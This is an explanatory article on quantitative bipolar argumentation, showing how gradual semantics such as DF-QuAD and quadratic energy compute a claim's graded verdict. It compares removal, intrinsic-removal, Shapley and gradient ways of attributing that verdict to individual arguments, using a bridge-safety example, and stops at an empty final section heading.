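# Attributing a Graded Verdict to Individual Arguments in Quantitative Argumentation

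## What is a graded verdict, and what does it mean to attribute it?

Quantitative argumentation is an area of artificial intelligence research that treats a debate as a graph. The nodes are arguments, the links are attacks and supports, and each argument has a number from 0 to 1 for how credible or important it seems on its own. A fixed rule then computes a second number for each argument that reflects the attacks on it and the supports for it. The second number for the claim under debate is the verdict, which is graded because it can fall anywhere from 0 (total rejection) to 1 (total acceptance).

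Quantitative argumentation grew out of P. M. Dung's 1995 abstract argumentation framework, which has attacks but no supports or numbers, and sorts arguments into those one can accept and those one cannot. Numbers help where a yes or no is too coarse. Potyka and Booth, in *Balancing Open-Mindedness and Conservativeness in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, list recommending products, aggregating reviews and explaining neural networks' predictions among the uses.

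A person who receives such a verdict will often want to know which arguments produced it. Attributing the verdict means giving each argument a number for how much it contributed, with a negative number if it lowered the claim's score. Machine learning researchers do something similar when they score a model's inputs by their effect on its output, and game theorists have long studied how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In argumentation, there is more than one way to divide up the result, even though every score, link and step of the calculation is open to inspection.

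### Arguments, links and scores

*Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition that most of the work on attribution uses. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, consists of a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation and a function τ that assigns each argument a base score between 0 and 1. (The paper uses "graph" instead of "framework", hence QBAG, and calls the base score "initial strength".) "Bipolar" refers to the two kinds of link, attack and support. No argument may both attack and support the same argument. An argument's final strength, σ, is the number it has after the attacks and supports have been taken into account. The topic argument is the one whose final strength somebody wants to explain. Any argument can be the topic argument, but in practice it is the claim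 that the debate is about.

Base scores come from outside the graph and can represent different things. *Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation* (Wang and Shen, 2026) mentions trustworthiness, votes and the probability of a belief. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (Potyka, 2018) suggests the reputation of an argument's source, or the number of likes and retweets the argument received. What they represent matters for attribution, because the effect of a small change in a base score is meaningful when the score counts votes, but much less so when it records whether a document is authentic.

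### From base scores to a verdict

A rule that turns base scores into final strengths is called a gradual semantics. Many exist, and *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) isolated the structure they share. For each argument, the rule first combines the strengths of all attackers and supporters into a single number, the aggregate, which is negative if the attackers prevail and positive if the supporters do. It then adjusts the argument's base score, down towards 0 or up towards 1, by an amount that depends on the aggregate. An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score.

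DF-QuAD, one of the two semantics that matter most here, aggregates by multiplication. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the final strengths of an argument's attackers and q₁, q₂ and so on for those of its supporters. The aggregate E is

E = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…

where a product with no factors counts as 1. The adjustment is linear:

σ = τ · (1 + E) if E is zero or negative, and σ = τ + (1 − τ) · E if E is positive.

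So an aggregate of −0.4 takes away 40 per cent of the base score, and an aggregate of +0.4 closes 40 per cent of the gap between the base score and 1. Because of the multiplication, each further attacker adds less force than it would have alone. Two attackers of strength 0.5 have a joint force of 0.75, and a single attacker of strength 1 already has the maximum force, so adding more attackers changes nothing.

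The first two letters of the name stand for "discontinuity-free". In an earlier algorithm, QuAD, a claim with very strong attackers and no supporter could sit at 0 and then jump to a fairly high value as soon as someone added one very weak supporter. In 2016 Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, designed the new algorithm to remove the jump. One of their examples simplifies a real problem from design engineering: who should control the ventilation in a room? Two arguments support a central building management system, namely that it saves energy and that elderly occupants need simpler settings, while three others attack the point about elderly occupants. With all base scores at 0.5, those three attacks push that point down to 0.0625, and the central system still ends at about 0.77. Leaving control to the users has one supporter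 and one attacker of equal strength and stays at 0.5. (The old and the new algorithm agree on this graph, since the sudden jump does not arise in it.)

Quadratic energy semantics, which Potyka proposed in 2018, aggregates by addition:

E = (q₁ + q₂ + …) − (p₁ + p₂ + …)

This sum can grow without limit, so the rule passes it through a curve that flattens out, h = E² / (1 + E²), and then adjusts the base score much as before:

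σ = τ · (1 − h) if E is zero or negative, and σ = τ + (1 − τ) · h if E is positive.

Because of the square, weak aggregates have very little effect. An aggregate of −0.1 lowers the base score by about one per cent, whereas DF-QuAD would lower it by ten per cent. Euler-based semantics, the third common rule, also adds and subtracts strengths, but it adjusts the base score through an exponential formula, and a claim's strength never falls below the square of its base score.

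The choice of rule can change a claim's final score substantially, as in an example from *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026). The claim that AI's effect on employment remains uncertain has a base score of 0.5. A confident argument that automation will cause massive job losses attacks it with strength 0.9, and two cautious arguments support it with strengths 0.1 and 0.2. Under DF-QuAD the aggregate is 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.62, which lowers the claim's score to 0.19. The score is 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under the Euler-based rule.

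The gap widens with more attackers. Potyka considers a claim with a base score of 0.9 and attackers that also have base scores of 0.9. Under quadratic energy, one attacker lowers the claim to about 0.50, ten lower it to 0.012 and a hundred to 0.001. Under the Euler-based rule, adding attackers lowers the same claim from 0.862 to 0.811, where it stays because it cannot fall below 0.81. Potyka calls a semantics "open-minded" if enough evidence can push a claim arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 whatever its base score, and the Euler-based rule does not meet this definition.

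All of these rules are open to dispute. Potyka and Booth object that under the open-minded ones, enough weak arguments can outweigh anything. Many reviews that find the acting in a film merely okay, for example, should not add up to a verdict that the acting is great. Alfano and colleagues object that in DF-QuAD, two attackers and one supporter, all at full strength, cancel out exactly, so the claim keeps its base score. They also object that quadratic energy depends only on the difference between the two sides, so two attackers against no supporters count the same as a hundred and two against a hundred. Mossakowski and Neuhaus doubt that everybody will ever accept a single semantics. An attribution explains why a particular rule produced a particular number, so if the rule handles a kind of debate badly, the attribution will faithfully explain a bad verdict.

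### The bridge

Suppose that an authority has to decide about an old bridge, and that the record contains three arguments.

- a: The bridge is safe to keep open.
- b: An inspector reported a crack in one of the main girders.
- c: The log of a strain sensor on that girder shows unusual readings.

The crack report attacks the claim that the bridge is safe. The sensor log supports the crack report but has no direct link to the claim. All three arguments have a base score of 0.5. Kampik and colleagues use this graph, without the bridge example, to introduce their contribution functions. We can call the graph "the chain".

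The calculation starts with the sensor log, which has no attackers or supporters and so keeps its base score of 0.5. The crack report has one supporter of strength 0.5 and no attackers, so under DF-QuAD its aggregate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This moves the report's strength half of the way from its base score of 0.5 to 1, giving 0.75. The claim has one attacker of strength 0.75 and no supporters, so its aggregate is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. This reduces the claim's base score of 0.5 by three quarters, giving a final strength of 0.125.

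Quadratic energy follows the same steps but makes smaller changes. The report's aggregate is 0.5, which the curve maps to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, so the report rises to 0.6. The claim's aggregate is then −0.6, which the curve maps to 0.36 / 1.36, or about 0.265, so the claim ends at about 0.368.

| Argument | Base score | Final strength, DF-QuAD | Final strength, quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, sensor log | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
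| b, crack report | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| a, bridge is safe | 0.5 | 0.125 | about 0.368 |

The Euler-based rule would leave the claim at about 0.413. The amount that an attribution has to explain therefore depends on the rule. The claim falls by 0.375 under DF-QuAD and by about 0.132 under quadratic energy.

Now take the DF-QuAD figure. How much of the 0.375 is due to the crack report, and how much to the sensor log?

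Only the report attacks the claim directly, but the log contributes to the fall by making the report a stronger attacker. How much of the fall is attributed to each depends on which is counted first. The report started with a strength of 0.5, and the log raised it by 0.25 to 0.75. One could divide the fall in the same proportion, attributing 0.25 to the report and 0.125 to the log. But suppose nobody gave the inspector any credence, so that the report's base score was 0. The log alone would then raise the report's strength to 0.5, and the claim would fall by 0.25, to 0.25. Counted in this order, the log accounts for 0.25 of the fall and the report's own credibility adds the last 0.125.

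The algebra shows where the trouble lies. For the chain, the DF-QuAD formulas collapse into

σ(a) = τ(a) · (1 − τ(b)) · (1 − τ(c))

and Kampik and colleagues multiply this out. The fall from the base score is then τ(a)τ(b) + τ(a)τ(c) − τ(a)τ(b)τ(c), or 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.125. The first term contains only the report's score and the claim's, the second only the log's and the claim's. The third contains all three scores, and it is there because the two pieces of evidence overlap: each makes the other partly redundant. Whoever wants to split the fall has to decide what to do with that overlap, and no amount of staring at the graph will supply the decision. There is another oddity in the formula. The base scores of the report and the log play exactly the same part in it, although the log can reach the claim only through the report. A method that looks at scores and a method that looks at which arguments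 are present have every chance of disagreeing about this graph.

### Three things that "what drove it?" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that "what drove the verdict?" is a loose way of talking, and people mean different things by it.

An argument's removal-based contribution is the difference between the actual verdict and the verdict we would have if the argument had never been made. To find the second verdict, we delete the argument and all its links and run the rule again. This measure is a natural choice when the argument's place in the record is in doubt, for instance because the inspector turns out to have looked at a different bridge.

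Someone else has to write up the fall from 0.5 to 0.125 for a committee and needs each argument's fair share of the change. The shares must add up to the whole change, so they have to account for the overlap between the report and the log. The Shapley value, a standard tool in game theory for such divisions, averages the effect of adding a participant over all the orders in which the participants could arrive. The Shapley-based contribution applies this method to arguments.

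The disagreement may instead be about degree. Everybody accepts that the sensor log exists and belongs in the record, but one engineer would give it a base score of 0.55 and another 0.45. They need to know how sensitive the verdict is to that score. The gradient-based contribution measures this as the rate at which the topic's final strength changes with the argument's base score, with everything else held fixed.

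Deleting an argument can have a different effect from setting its base score to 0, because an argument with a base score of 0 can still pass on the effect of its supporters. For the sensor log, the two changes have the same effect, since its final strength falls to 0 and an argument with a final strength of 0 has no effect on anything under these rules. If the crack report's base score is set to 0, as before, the log still lifts the report to 0.5 and the claim ends at 0.25. If the report is deleted, the log has nothing left to support and the claim goes back to 0.5.

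Kampik and colleagues make much the same distinction. Removal and the Shapley value both work by taking arguments out of the graph, so both concern an argument's existence, whereas the gradient concerns the local effect of changing its score. They say the gradient answers "a fundamentally different question". This seems right, but the difference between removal and the Shapley value matters just as much to a reader of attributions. Removal involves a single alternative, the same debate without the argument, while the Shapley value averages the argument's effect over many partial debates, most of which nobody held.

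Removal, the Shapley value and the gradient are all contribution functions. For a given QBAF, gradual semantics and topic argument a, a contribution function assigns each argument x a number, Ctrbₐ(x), which is supposed to measure x's influence on a's final strength. A negative number means that x lowered the topic's final strength. The function may leave some values undefined. Removal and the Shapley value leave the topic's contribution to itself undefined because removing the topic leaves no verdict to compare, whereas the gradient defines it because the topic's own base score can always be varied. Contributions also change with the semantics, even if the graph and all the base scores stay the same. Kampik and colleagues compare four contribution functions (these three and a variant of removal) under five semantics, and none of the four meets every requirement they formulate.

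### Why the graphs have no cycles

They restrict all these results to acyclic graphs, in which no path of links leads from an argument back to itself. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) makes the same assumption and calls it common in the literature.

This is because a graph with cycles may have no verdict. In an acyclic graph, we can order the arguments so that each comes after its attackers and supporters, as with the log, the report and the claim. Each final strength then takes a single calculation from numbers already fixed. Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved that all well-behaved semantics of the two-step type yield final strengths on every acyclic graph, and Potyka showed that one pass through the arguments computes them in time proportional to the size of the graph.

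Arguments in a cycle depend on one another, so none of them can be evaluated first. The rule has to begin with the base scores, update every argument at once, and repeat until the strengths settle, which they don't always do. Potyka gives an example with two arguments, each of which attacks itself and supports the other, and base scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Under DF-QuAD, the first argument's strength goes from 0.9 to 0.18, then to about 0.96, 0.06 and 0.99, while the second's moves in the opposite direction, and the pair ends up alternating between the two extremes forever. Quadratic energy also ends up oscillating on this graph. More generally, Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved that no semantics that aggregates by adding strengths can settle on all graphs.

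Without a final strength there is nothing to attribute, and removal and the Shapley value need more than one, because they compare the full graph with versions that are missing some arguments. Deleting arguments from an acyclic graph cannot create a cycle, so every smaller graph also has a verdict. In a cyclic graph, the strengths might settle in the full graph but not in one of the reduced graphs, and then the comparison fails. The gradient has a similar problem. Kampik and colleagues obtain it by writing the topic's final strength as one formula in the base scores, substituting for each attacker and supporter in turn, and in a cycle this substitution would never end.

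Kampik and colleagues argue that many applications meet this restriction because they have a clear hierarchy or an order in time, which prevents cycles. A debate in which every contribution replies to an earlier one is an example. But some natural uses do involve cycles. Potyka and Booth describe graphs for judging unreliable sources, in which claims and the sources that make them add to each other's credibility. In their example with four sources, quadratic energy converges but DF-QuAD does not.

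There are several ways to handle cycles, each with a drawback. Damping the rule makes it always settle, but also limits how far evidence can move a claim. Mossakowski and Neuhaus found a semantics that settles on every graph by counting only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter, but Potyka points out that it can never shift a claim by more than 0.25. He prefers to replace the abrupt updates with a continuous flow, which does settle on the two-argument example. Neither he nor his coauthor Booth knows of a graph on which the continuous version fails, though there is no proof that none exists. Wang and Shen guarantee final values for every graph by giving each argument two values, one for acceptability and one for rejectability. The verdict is then a pair of numbers, so a contribution function that explains a single final strength would have to be redefined to apply to it.

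## What does removing an argument show?

Removal is the simplest of the three contribution functions. Kampik and colleagues write the removal-based contribution of an argument x to a topic argument a as

Ctrbₐ(x) = σ(a) − σ₋ₓ(a)

where σ₋ₓ(a) is the topic's final strength once x and all its links are gone, with all the other base scores unchanged.

In the bridge example under DF-QuAD, the claim that the bridge is safe has a final score of 0.125. Without the crack report it would go back to 0.5, so the report's contribution is 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375. If the inspector turned out to have looked at a different bridge, the claim's score would therefore rise by 0.375. Without the sensor log, the report would keep its base score of 0.5 and the claim would end at 0.25, so the log's contribution is 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125.

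The two contributions sum to −0.5, but the claim fell by only 0.375, because the sum counts the log's effect twice. Deleting the log removes the 0.125 that it added to the fall by strengthening the report. Deleting the report removes the whole fall, including that 0.125, because the log affects the claim only through the report. Quadratic energy has the same problem on a smaller scale. The contributions are about −0.132 and −0.032, but the claim fell by only 0.132. So it would be a mistake to present removal-based contributions as shares of a verdict.

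Removal satisfies counterfactuality under every semantics. Counterfactuality requires that an argument's contribution match what deleting it would do. The quantitative version of this requirement restates the definition of removal, and Kampik and colleagues call the result trivial. It gives anyone who doubts that deletion is the right comparison no independent reason to prefer removal.

### Counting only an argument's own base score

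A third of the report's −0.375 depends on support from the log, so one might object to attributing all of it to the report. A variant that Kampik and colleagues call intrinsic removal excludes such support by first cutting every link that leads into the argument, which leaves the argument with only its base score. The intrinsic contribution is the topic's final strength in this trimmed graph minus its final strength when the argument is removed.

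To find the crack report's intrinsic contribution, we cut the log's support for it, which leaves the report at 0.5 and the claim at 0.25. Without the report, the claim is at 0.5, so the report's intrinsic contribution is −0.25. The log has no incoming links to cut, so its contribution stays at −0.125. The two contributions now sum to −0.375, which equals the claim's total fall.

They do so because the arguments in the chain form a single line. In a graph with branches, the sum usually differs from the actual change in the score, as in a film-rating example that Kampik and colleagues work through under DF-QuAD. The quality of the acting and directing supports the film's rating, the writing attacks it, and the performances of two particular actors support the point about acting. Acting contributes 0.051 by plain removal and 0.032 by the intrinsic variant, which excludes what the two performances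 add to it. Over all five arguments, the contributions sum to 0.074 by plain removal and 0.054 by the variant, while the film's score rose by about 0.058.

The variant makes sense for questions about a source's own credibility. Someone deciding how much weight to give inspectors' reports in future would not want this inspector's influence inflated by a sensor reading that happened to match his report.

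Kampik and colleagues object that this approach departs from the "topological reality" of the graph. In the trimmed graph, the sensor log exists but supports nothing, and nobody in the debate put forward such a log. The calculation for the report subtracts 0.5 from 0.25, so it never uses the actual verdict of 0.125.

This can give wrong answers. In the earlier case, the crack report has a base score of 0 and the claim still ends at 0.25 because of the log. Deleting the report would return the claim to 0.5, yet the report's intrinsic contribution is 0. Kampik and colleagues use a case of this type to prove that the variant violates counterfactuality. They also found a graph where, under the Euler-based semantics, the variant and plain removal give contributions of opposite sign, although both are only a few millionths in size.

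The variant also assumes an order for the two pieces of evidence without a stated reason. It treats the report as if it had come first and attributes the rest of the fall to the log. If the log had come first, it would have had nothing to support and so no effect on the claim, and the whole fall of 0.375 would have been attributed to the report.

### From attack graphs to bipolar graphs

In 2019, Jérôme Delobelle and Serena Villata introduced the idea of cutting an argument off from its neighbours before measuring it, for graphs that contain only attacks. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) restates the measure and revises it. The original measure is the target's strength after deleting the direct attackers of the argument under study, minus the target's strength after deleting the argument itself. The measure also works for a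 set of arguments.

Deleting an attacker also removes its effects elsewhere in the graph. Suppose the sensor log attacked the claim directly as well as supporting the crack report. To isolate the report in the style of the 2019 measure, we would delete the log. The claim would then have one attacker of strength 0.5 and a score of 0.25. Deleting the report instead would leave the log as the only attacker, also of strength 0.5, so the score would again be 0.25. The report's contribution would be 0, even though it attacks the claim and nothing rebuts it. If we cut only the link from the log to the report, the report's contribution is −0.125.

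Al Anaissy and colleagues found the same defect in a graph where two arguments attack each other and share a target, and another in arguments that attack themselves. Their revision removes the attacks but keeps the attackers.

A version that cut links, for graphs with supports as well as attacks, had already appeared by then in a 2022 workshop paper by Čyras, Kampik and Weng, *Dispute Trees as Explanations in Quantitative (Bipolar) Argumentation*. They wanted to explain a verdict as a dispute between proponents and opponents of the claim, so they had to sort the arguments into these two camps. The links alone don't always determine which camp an argument belongs to, since it might attack both a supporter and an attacker of the claim. The sign of a contribution function does, so they listed four candidate functions: plain removal, the variant with cut links, a Shapley value and a gradient.

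They also considered Delobelle and Villata's objection that plain removal ignores how much of an argument's effect comes from its own supporters and attackers. They replied that an argument "absorbs" these contributions because they could not reach the topic without it, but they did not try to settle the question. The reply seems right about the crack report, since the log would have nothing to support without it, but the log's effect is still counted twice.

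Kampik and colleagues describe the 2022 paper as the first to introduce contribution functions to quantitative bipolar argumentation. But Al Anaissy and colleagues mention a near precedent from 2021, in which Himeur and others measured the impact of individual arguments in weighted bipolar graphs and combined the results to find the most influential participant in a debate.

The graph that opens the 2022 paper is a good test of removal, because the two sides are almost balanced. Under quadratic energy, the claim rises from 0.5 to 0.519. Čyras and colleagues report gradients for this graph, but it is easy to delete the arguments one at a time instead:

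| Argument deleted | Its base score | Claim without it | Removal-based contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supporter of the claim | 0.2 | 0.500 | +0.018 |
| Strong supporter of the claim | 0.65 | 0.415 | +0.104 |
| Attacker of the claim | 0.85 | 0.702 | −0.183 |
| Argument that attacks the weak supporter and supports the attacker | 0.4 | 0.576 | −0.058 |
| Argument that attacks the attacker | 1 | 0.499 | +0.020 |

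Each sign is sensible, including the plus for the argument that helps the claim by attacking its attacker. But the contributions sum to about −0.099, which suggests that the debate hurt the claim, when the claim actually rose by 0.019. This mismatch is mostly due to the attacker. With it, the two sides nearly cancel and the claim hardly moves, but without it the supporters would raise the claim to 0.70.

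### Redundant attackers

So far, the total of the contributions has been too large or has had the wrong sign. Removal's most serious weakness is that it can also miss an effect entirely.

Suppose two inspectors independently report a crack in a bridge's girder, and both reports have a strength of 1. The claim that the bridge is safe has a base score of 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, one attacker of strength 1 is enough to lower the claim's strength to 0, so deleting either report leaves it at 0. Each report therefore has a removal-based contribution of 0, although together they lowered the claim's strength from 0.5 to 0.

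Kampik and colleagues use this graph to show that, under DF-QuAD, removal violates contribution existence, the requirement that at least one argument have a non-zero contribution whenever the topic's score has changed from its initial value. Intrinsic removal gives the same result, because neither report has incoming links to cut.

A contribution is exactly 0 only at full strength, but the problem remains at slightly lower strengths. With two reports of strength 0.9, the claim falls from 0.5 to 0.005. Deleting either report would raise it to only 0.05, so each has a contribution of −0.045. Together, the two contributions account for less than a fifth of the fall.

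Quadratic energy does somewhat better because it adds strengths, so a second attacker always changes the aggregate. With two attackers of strength 1, the aggregate is −2, the curve turns this into 4/5, and the claim falls by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1. Removing one attacker would raise the claim to 0.25, so each attacker has a contribution of −0.15, and together they account for 0.3 of the 0.4 drop.

Kampik and colleagues prove that removal always satisfies contribution existence under quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule. But a non-zero contribution can be tiny. They consider a claim with a base score of 0.5 and up to twenty supporters of strength 1. With ten supporters, the claim's strength rises by about 0.495 under quadratic energy, but deleting any one of them would lower it by only about 0.001. They say such small numbers can be considered misleading, given how large each supporter's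 proportional effect still is.

A contribution of 0 is the right result for someone who wants to know whether removing one doubtful report would change the outcome. The other report is enough to defeat the claim, so there is little point in checking this one first. But the two zeros don't mean that both reports can be ignored, because once one is removed, the other's contribution changes from 0 to −0.5. A list of removal-based contributions is therefore valid for only one deletion at a time and has to be recomputed after each one. This also means that anyone who can enter the same strong argument twice can make both copies look irrelevant.

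Deleting the two reports together shows their joint effect, and *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) extends contribution functions to groups of arguments. The Shapley value still measures the contribution of single arguments, but it avoids the problem because its calculation also includes debates in which only one of the reports is present.

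### Overdetermined causes

This problem is well known in the philosophy of causation. On a simple counterfactual view, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This view fails when an effect is overdetermined, meaning it has more causes than it needs. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the example of a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote changed the outcome, so on this view no vote caused the victory. If the candidate had won 6 to 5, each of the six votes for them would count as a cause.

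Their solution builds on a definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl, in which an event can count as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some change of circumstances. In the 11–0 election, each vote would have been decisive if five other voters had switched sides. Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on it. Events that are not causes have a degree of 0. Each voter has a degree of 1/6 in the 11–0 election, and each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1 in the 6–5 election.

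This could repair the case of the two inspectors. Suppose the outcome is that the claim ends at 0. Each report becomes decisive once we delete one other argument, the other report, so k is 1 and each report has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. With three such reports, it would be 1/3. The scores shrink as the redundancy grows, but they never reach 0. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, says that the measure captures, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility.

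It fits graded verdicts less well, because responsibility is always for an outcome that either happened or didn't. To apply it to a final strength, we need a threshold, and the scores depend on which one we pick. In the original bridge example with one report and one log, let the outcome be that the claim ends below 0.2. Deleting either argument would lift the claim above 0.2, so both have a degree of 1. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the report still has a degree of 1, but deleting the log only lifts the claim to 0.25. The log's responsibility then depends on which changes we allow. If we can only delete arguments, it has none. If we can also set the report's base score to 0, the log becomes decisive after that one change and has a degree of 1/2.

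Degrees of responsibility aren't shares either, since they sum to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and to 6 in the 6–5 one. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) also criticizes the definition for not accounting for how many different contingencies a cause has. Chockler and Halpern show that computing degrees of responsibility exactly is at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems, even when every variable has only two values, so a fast exact method for large graphs is unlikely.

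Nobody appears to have published work applying degree of responsibility to QBAFs. The nearest work is probably *Integrating Temporality and Causality into Acyclic Argumentation Frameworks using a Transition System* (2023), which applies a formal notion of causation to acyclic Dung-style graphs, which have no scores. It uses a different test for causes, but mentions Halpern and Pearl's approach as another way to handle overdetermination in argumentation.

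Chockler and Halpern's approach should extend to QBAFs without much extra machinery. Their models have no cycles, and each variable is a function of others. An acyclic QBAF already has this form, since each argument's final strength is a function of its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters. Choosing the threshold and the permitted changes would be harder, and the graph doesn't determine either.

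## How does the Shapley value divide a verdict among arguments?

Unlike a degree of responsibility, the Shapley value needs no threshold, and its shares always add up to the whole change in the verdict. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn something together and divide it. Such a game has a set of players and a function that gives every group of players a value. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) describes a group's value as the money it would make by working together.

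Kampik and colleagues turn a verdict into a game by treating every argument except the topic as a player. The payoff is the change in the topic's strength. (Al Anaissy and colleagues do something similar for graphs that contain only attacks.)

### Averaging over orders

Suppose the arguments enter the debate one at a time, and we note how far each one moves the claim when it arrives. The result depends on the order, so we go through every order and take the average. The bridge example has only two arguments besides the claim, so there are two orders. Under DF-QuAD they give:

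| Order of arrival | Crack report's effect | Sensor log's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Report, then log | 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 | 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125 |
| Log, then report | 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Average | −0.3125 | −0.0625 |

The log has no effect when it is added first, because it has nothing to support. The two averages sum to −0.375, the claim's final strength minus its base score. (One sentence in Kampik and colleagues' paper reverses this subtraction, but the paper's table and formal requirement use the correct order.) Under quadratic energy, the report gets about −0.116 and the log about −0.016, which again sum to the change in the claim's strength, −0.132.

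Listing the orders soon becomes tedious, since ten arguments can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders. The usual formula groups them. Let n be the number of arguments other than the topic a, and let v(B) be the topic's final strength when the graph contains only the topic and the arguments in the set B. Then

Ctrbₐ(x) = Σ w(B) · (v(B + x) − v(B)), with w(B) = |B|! · (n − |B| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every set B that contains neither x nor a, and |B| is the number of arguments in B. The weight w(B) is the share of orders in which the members of B, and no other arguments, come before x. The members of B can come in |B|! orders, the arguments after x can come in (n − |B| − 1)! orders, and there are n! orders in total. In the bridge example, both weights are 1/2.

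The Shapley value gives the two inspectors' reports a sensible score of −0.25 each, whereas removal gave each 0. The report added first lowers the claim from 0.5 to 0, the other then has no effect, and each report comes first in half of the orders. If the reports have a strength of 0.9 instead of 1, each gets about −0.248, compared with −0.045 by removal.

### Why the values add up

Whatever order the arguments are added in, the claim starts at its base score and ends at its final strength. The changes from adding each argument therefore sum to the total change in every order, and so do their averages over all orders, which are the Shapley values. Kampik and colleagues prove that Shapley values have this property under all five semantics they study. None of their other contribution functions guarantees it under any of the five.

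The five-argument graph from Čyras, Kampik and Weng's 2022 paper was a bad case for removal, whose contributions summed to about −0.099 although the claim rose by 0.019. Going through all 32 sets of arguments under quadratic energy gives these Shapley values:

| Argument | Removal-based contribution | Shapley-based contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supporter of the claim | +0.018 | +0.033 |
| Strong supporter of the claim | +0.104 | +0.146 |
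| Attacker of the claim | −0.183 | −0.168 |
| Argument that attacks the weak supporter and supports the attacker | −0.058 | −0.020 |
| Argument that attacks the attacker | +0.020 | +0.028 |
| Sum | −0.099 | +0.019 |

The total is now right, but the fourth argument's Shapley value understates the effect of deleting it. Removing it from the full debate would raise the claim's strength by 0.058, almost three times the size of its Shapley value. The fourth argument mainly works by strengthening the attacker against the fifth argument, so it has little effect until both the attacker and the fifth argument are present. In two thirds of the orders, at least one of them is added after the fourth. Someone who has time to check only one of the last two arguments should check the fourth because it has the larger effect on this verdict, even though the fifth has the larger Shapley value.

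Evidence that affects the topic only through another argument also gets less credit. In Kampik and colleagues' film example, the directing and the first actor's performance have the same removal-based contribution to the rating, 0.0078, but their Shapley values are 0.0112 and 0.0041. The directing supports the rating directly, whereas the performance supports the point about acting and has no effect until that point is added. The point about acting comes first in only half of the orders, so the performance gets about half of its removal-based contribution. The sensor log gets exactly half of its own for the same reason. For an argument at the far end of a single chain, the fraction is 1/2 with one argument in between, 1/3 with two and 1/10 with nine. A decisive reply deep in a debate will therefore tend to have a small Shapley value.

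### Many equal supporters

The Shapley value also does better than removal on the claim with up to twenty supporters of strength 1. Under quadratic energy, the first supporter added raises the claim by 0.25, the second by 0.15, the third by 0.05, and the tenth by only about 0.001. The Shapley value averages each supporter's effect over all possible orders, so identical supporters get equal shares of the total rise. With ten supporters, each share is about 0.05, whereas removal and the gradient both give each supporter about 0.001.

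The complaint that such tiny numbers are misleading is fair if the reader wants to know where a rise of 0.495 came from, because ten contributions of 0.001 account for almost none of it. But 0.05 would mislead a reader who expects the claim to drop by that much when one supporter withdraws, because it would drop by only 0.001.

Equal shares also depend on how people count arguments. Suppose the second inspector files the same report twice, under two headings. There are now three attackers of strength 1, and each gets about −0.167. The second inspector's two copies together get −0.333, and the first inspector's share shrinks by a third, although the extra copy adds no information about the bridge. The problem was worse under removal, where duplication made the contributions vanish. With the Shapley value, treating the two copies as a single player restores each inspector's share to −0.25,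 but only if someone recognizes that they are copies.

### What does it mean for an argument to be absent?

People often defend the Shapley value by citing a theorem, restated in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, that it is the only measure that satisfies four axioms. In the classical version, the values must add up to the total, players who make the same difference to every group must get the same value, and a player who never makes a difference must get 0. The fourth axiom says that a player's value in the sum of two games must equal the sum of that player's values in each game.

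A verdict can have more than one Shapley-based attribution, because the theorem starts from a game, and someone must first decide what each group of arguments is worth in it. That means deciding what happens to the arguments outside the group. Kampik and colleagues delete them. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation as adding an argument to parts of the graph, which is equivalent because arguments not yet added are missing along with their links.

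We could instead leave every argument in the graph and give the absent ones a base score of 0. The report can then still pass on the log's support, so the claim falls to 0.25 if only the log is "present", as it does if only the report is. Whichever argument comes first now gets −0.25 and the other gets −0.125, so each averages −0.1875.

The log's share of the fall has risen from a sixth to a half, although the graph, base scores, semantics and averaging formula are unchanged. Both attributions add up to −0.375, and each satisfies the four axioms for its own game. The split is equal because the two base scores are interchangeable in the chain's formula.

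The difference is clearer if nobody believes the inspector, so that the report's base score is 0 from the start. The log then lowers the claim's final score to 0.25. With deletion, the report and the log get −0.125 each, because neither can affect the claim without the other. With the zero-score version, the report gets 0 and the log gets the full −0.25.

Deleting the report suits a dispute about whether it belongs in the record, and setting its score to zero suits a dispute about whether anyone should have believed it. Absent arguments could also be set to 0.5 if that score stands for "no opinion", but this would leave nothing to explain in the original bridge example, where every argument already has that score. Anyone who quotes an argument's Shapley value should therefore say what "absent" means, or the reader can't tell whether the log accounts for a sixth of the fall or half of it.

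### The cost of exact values

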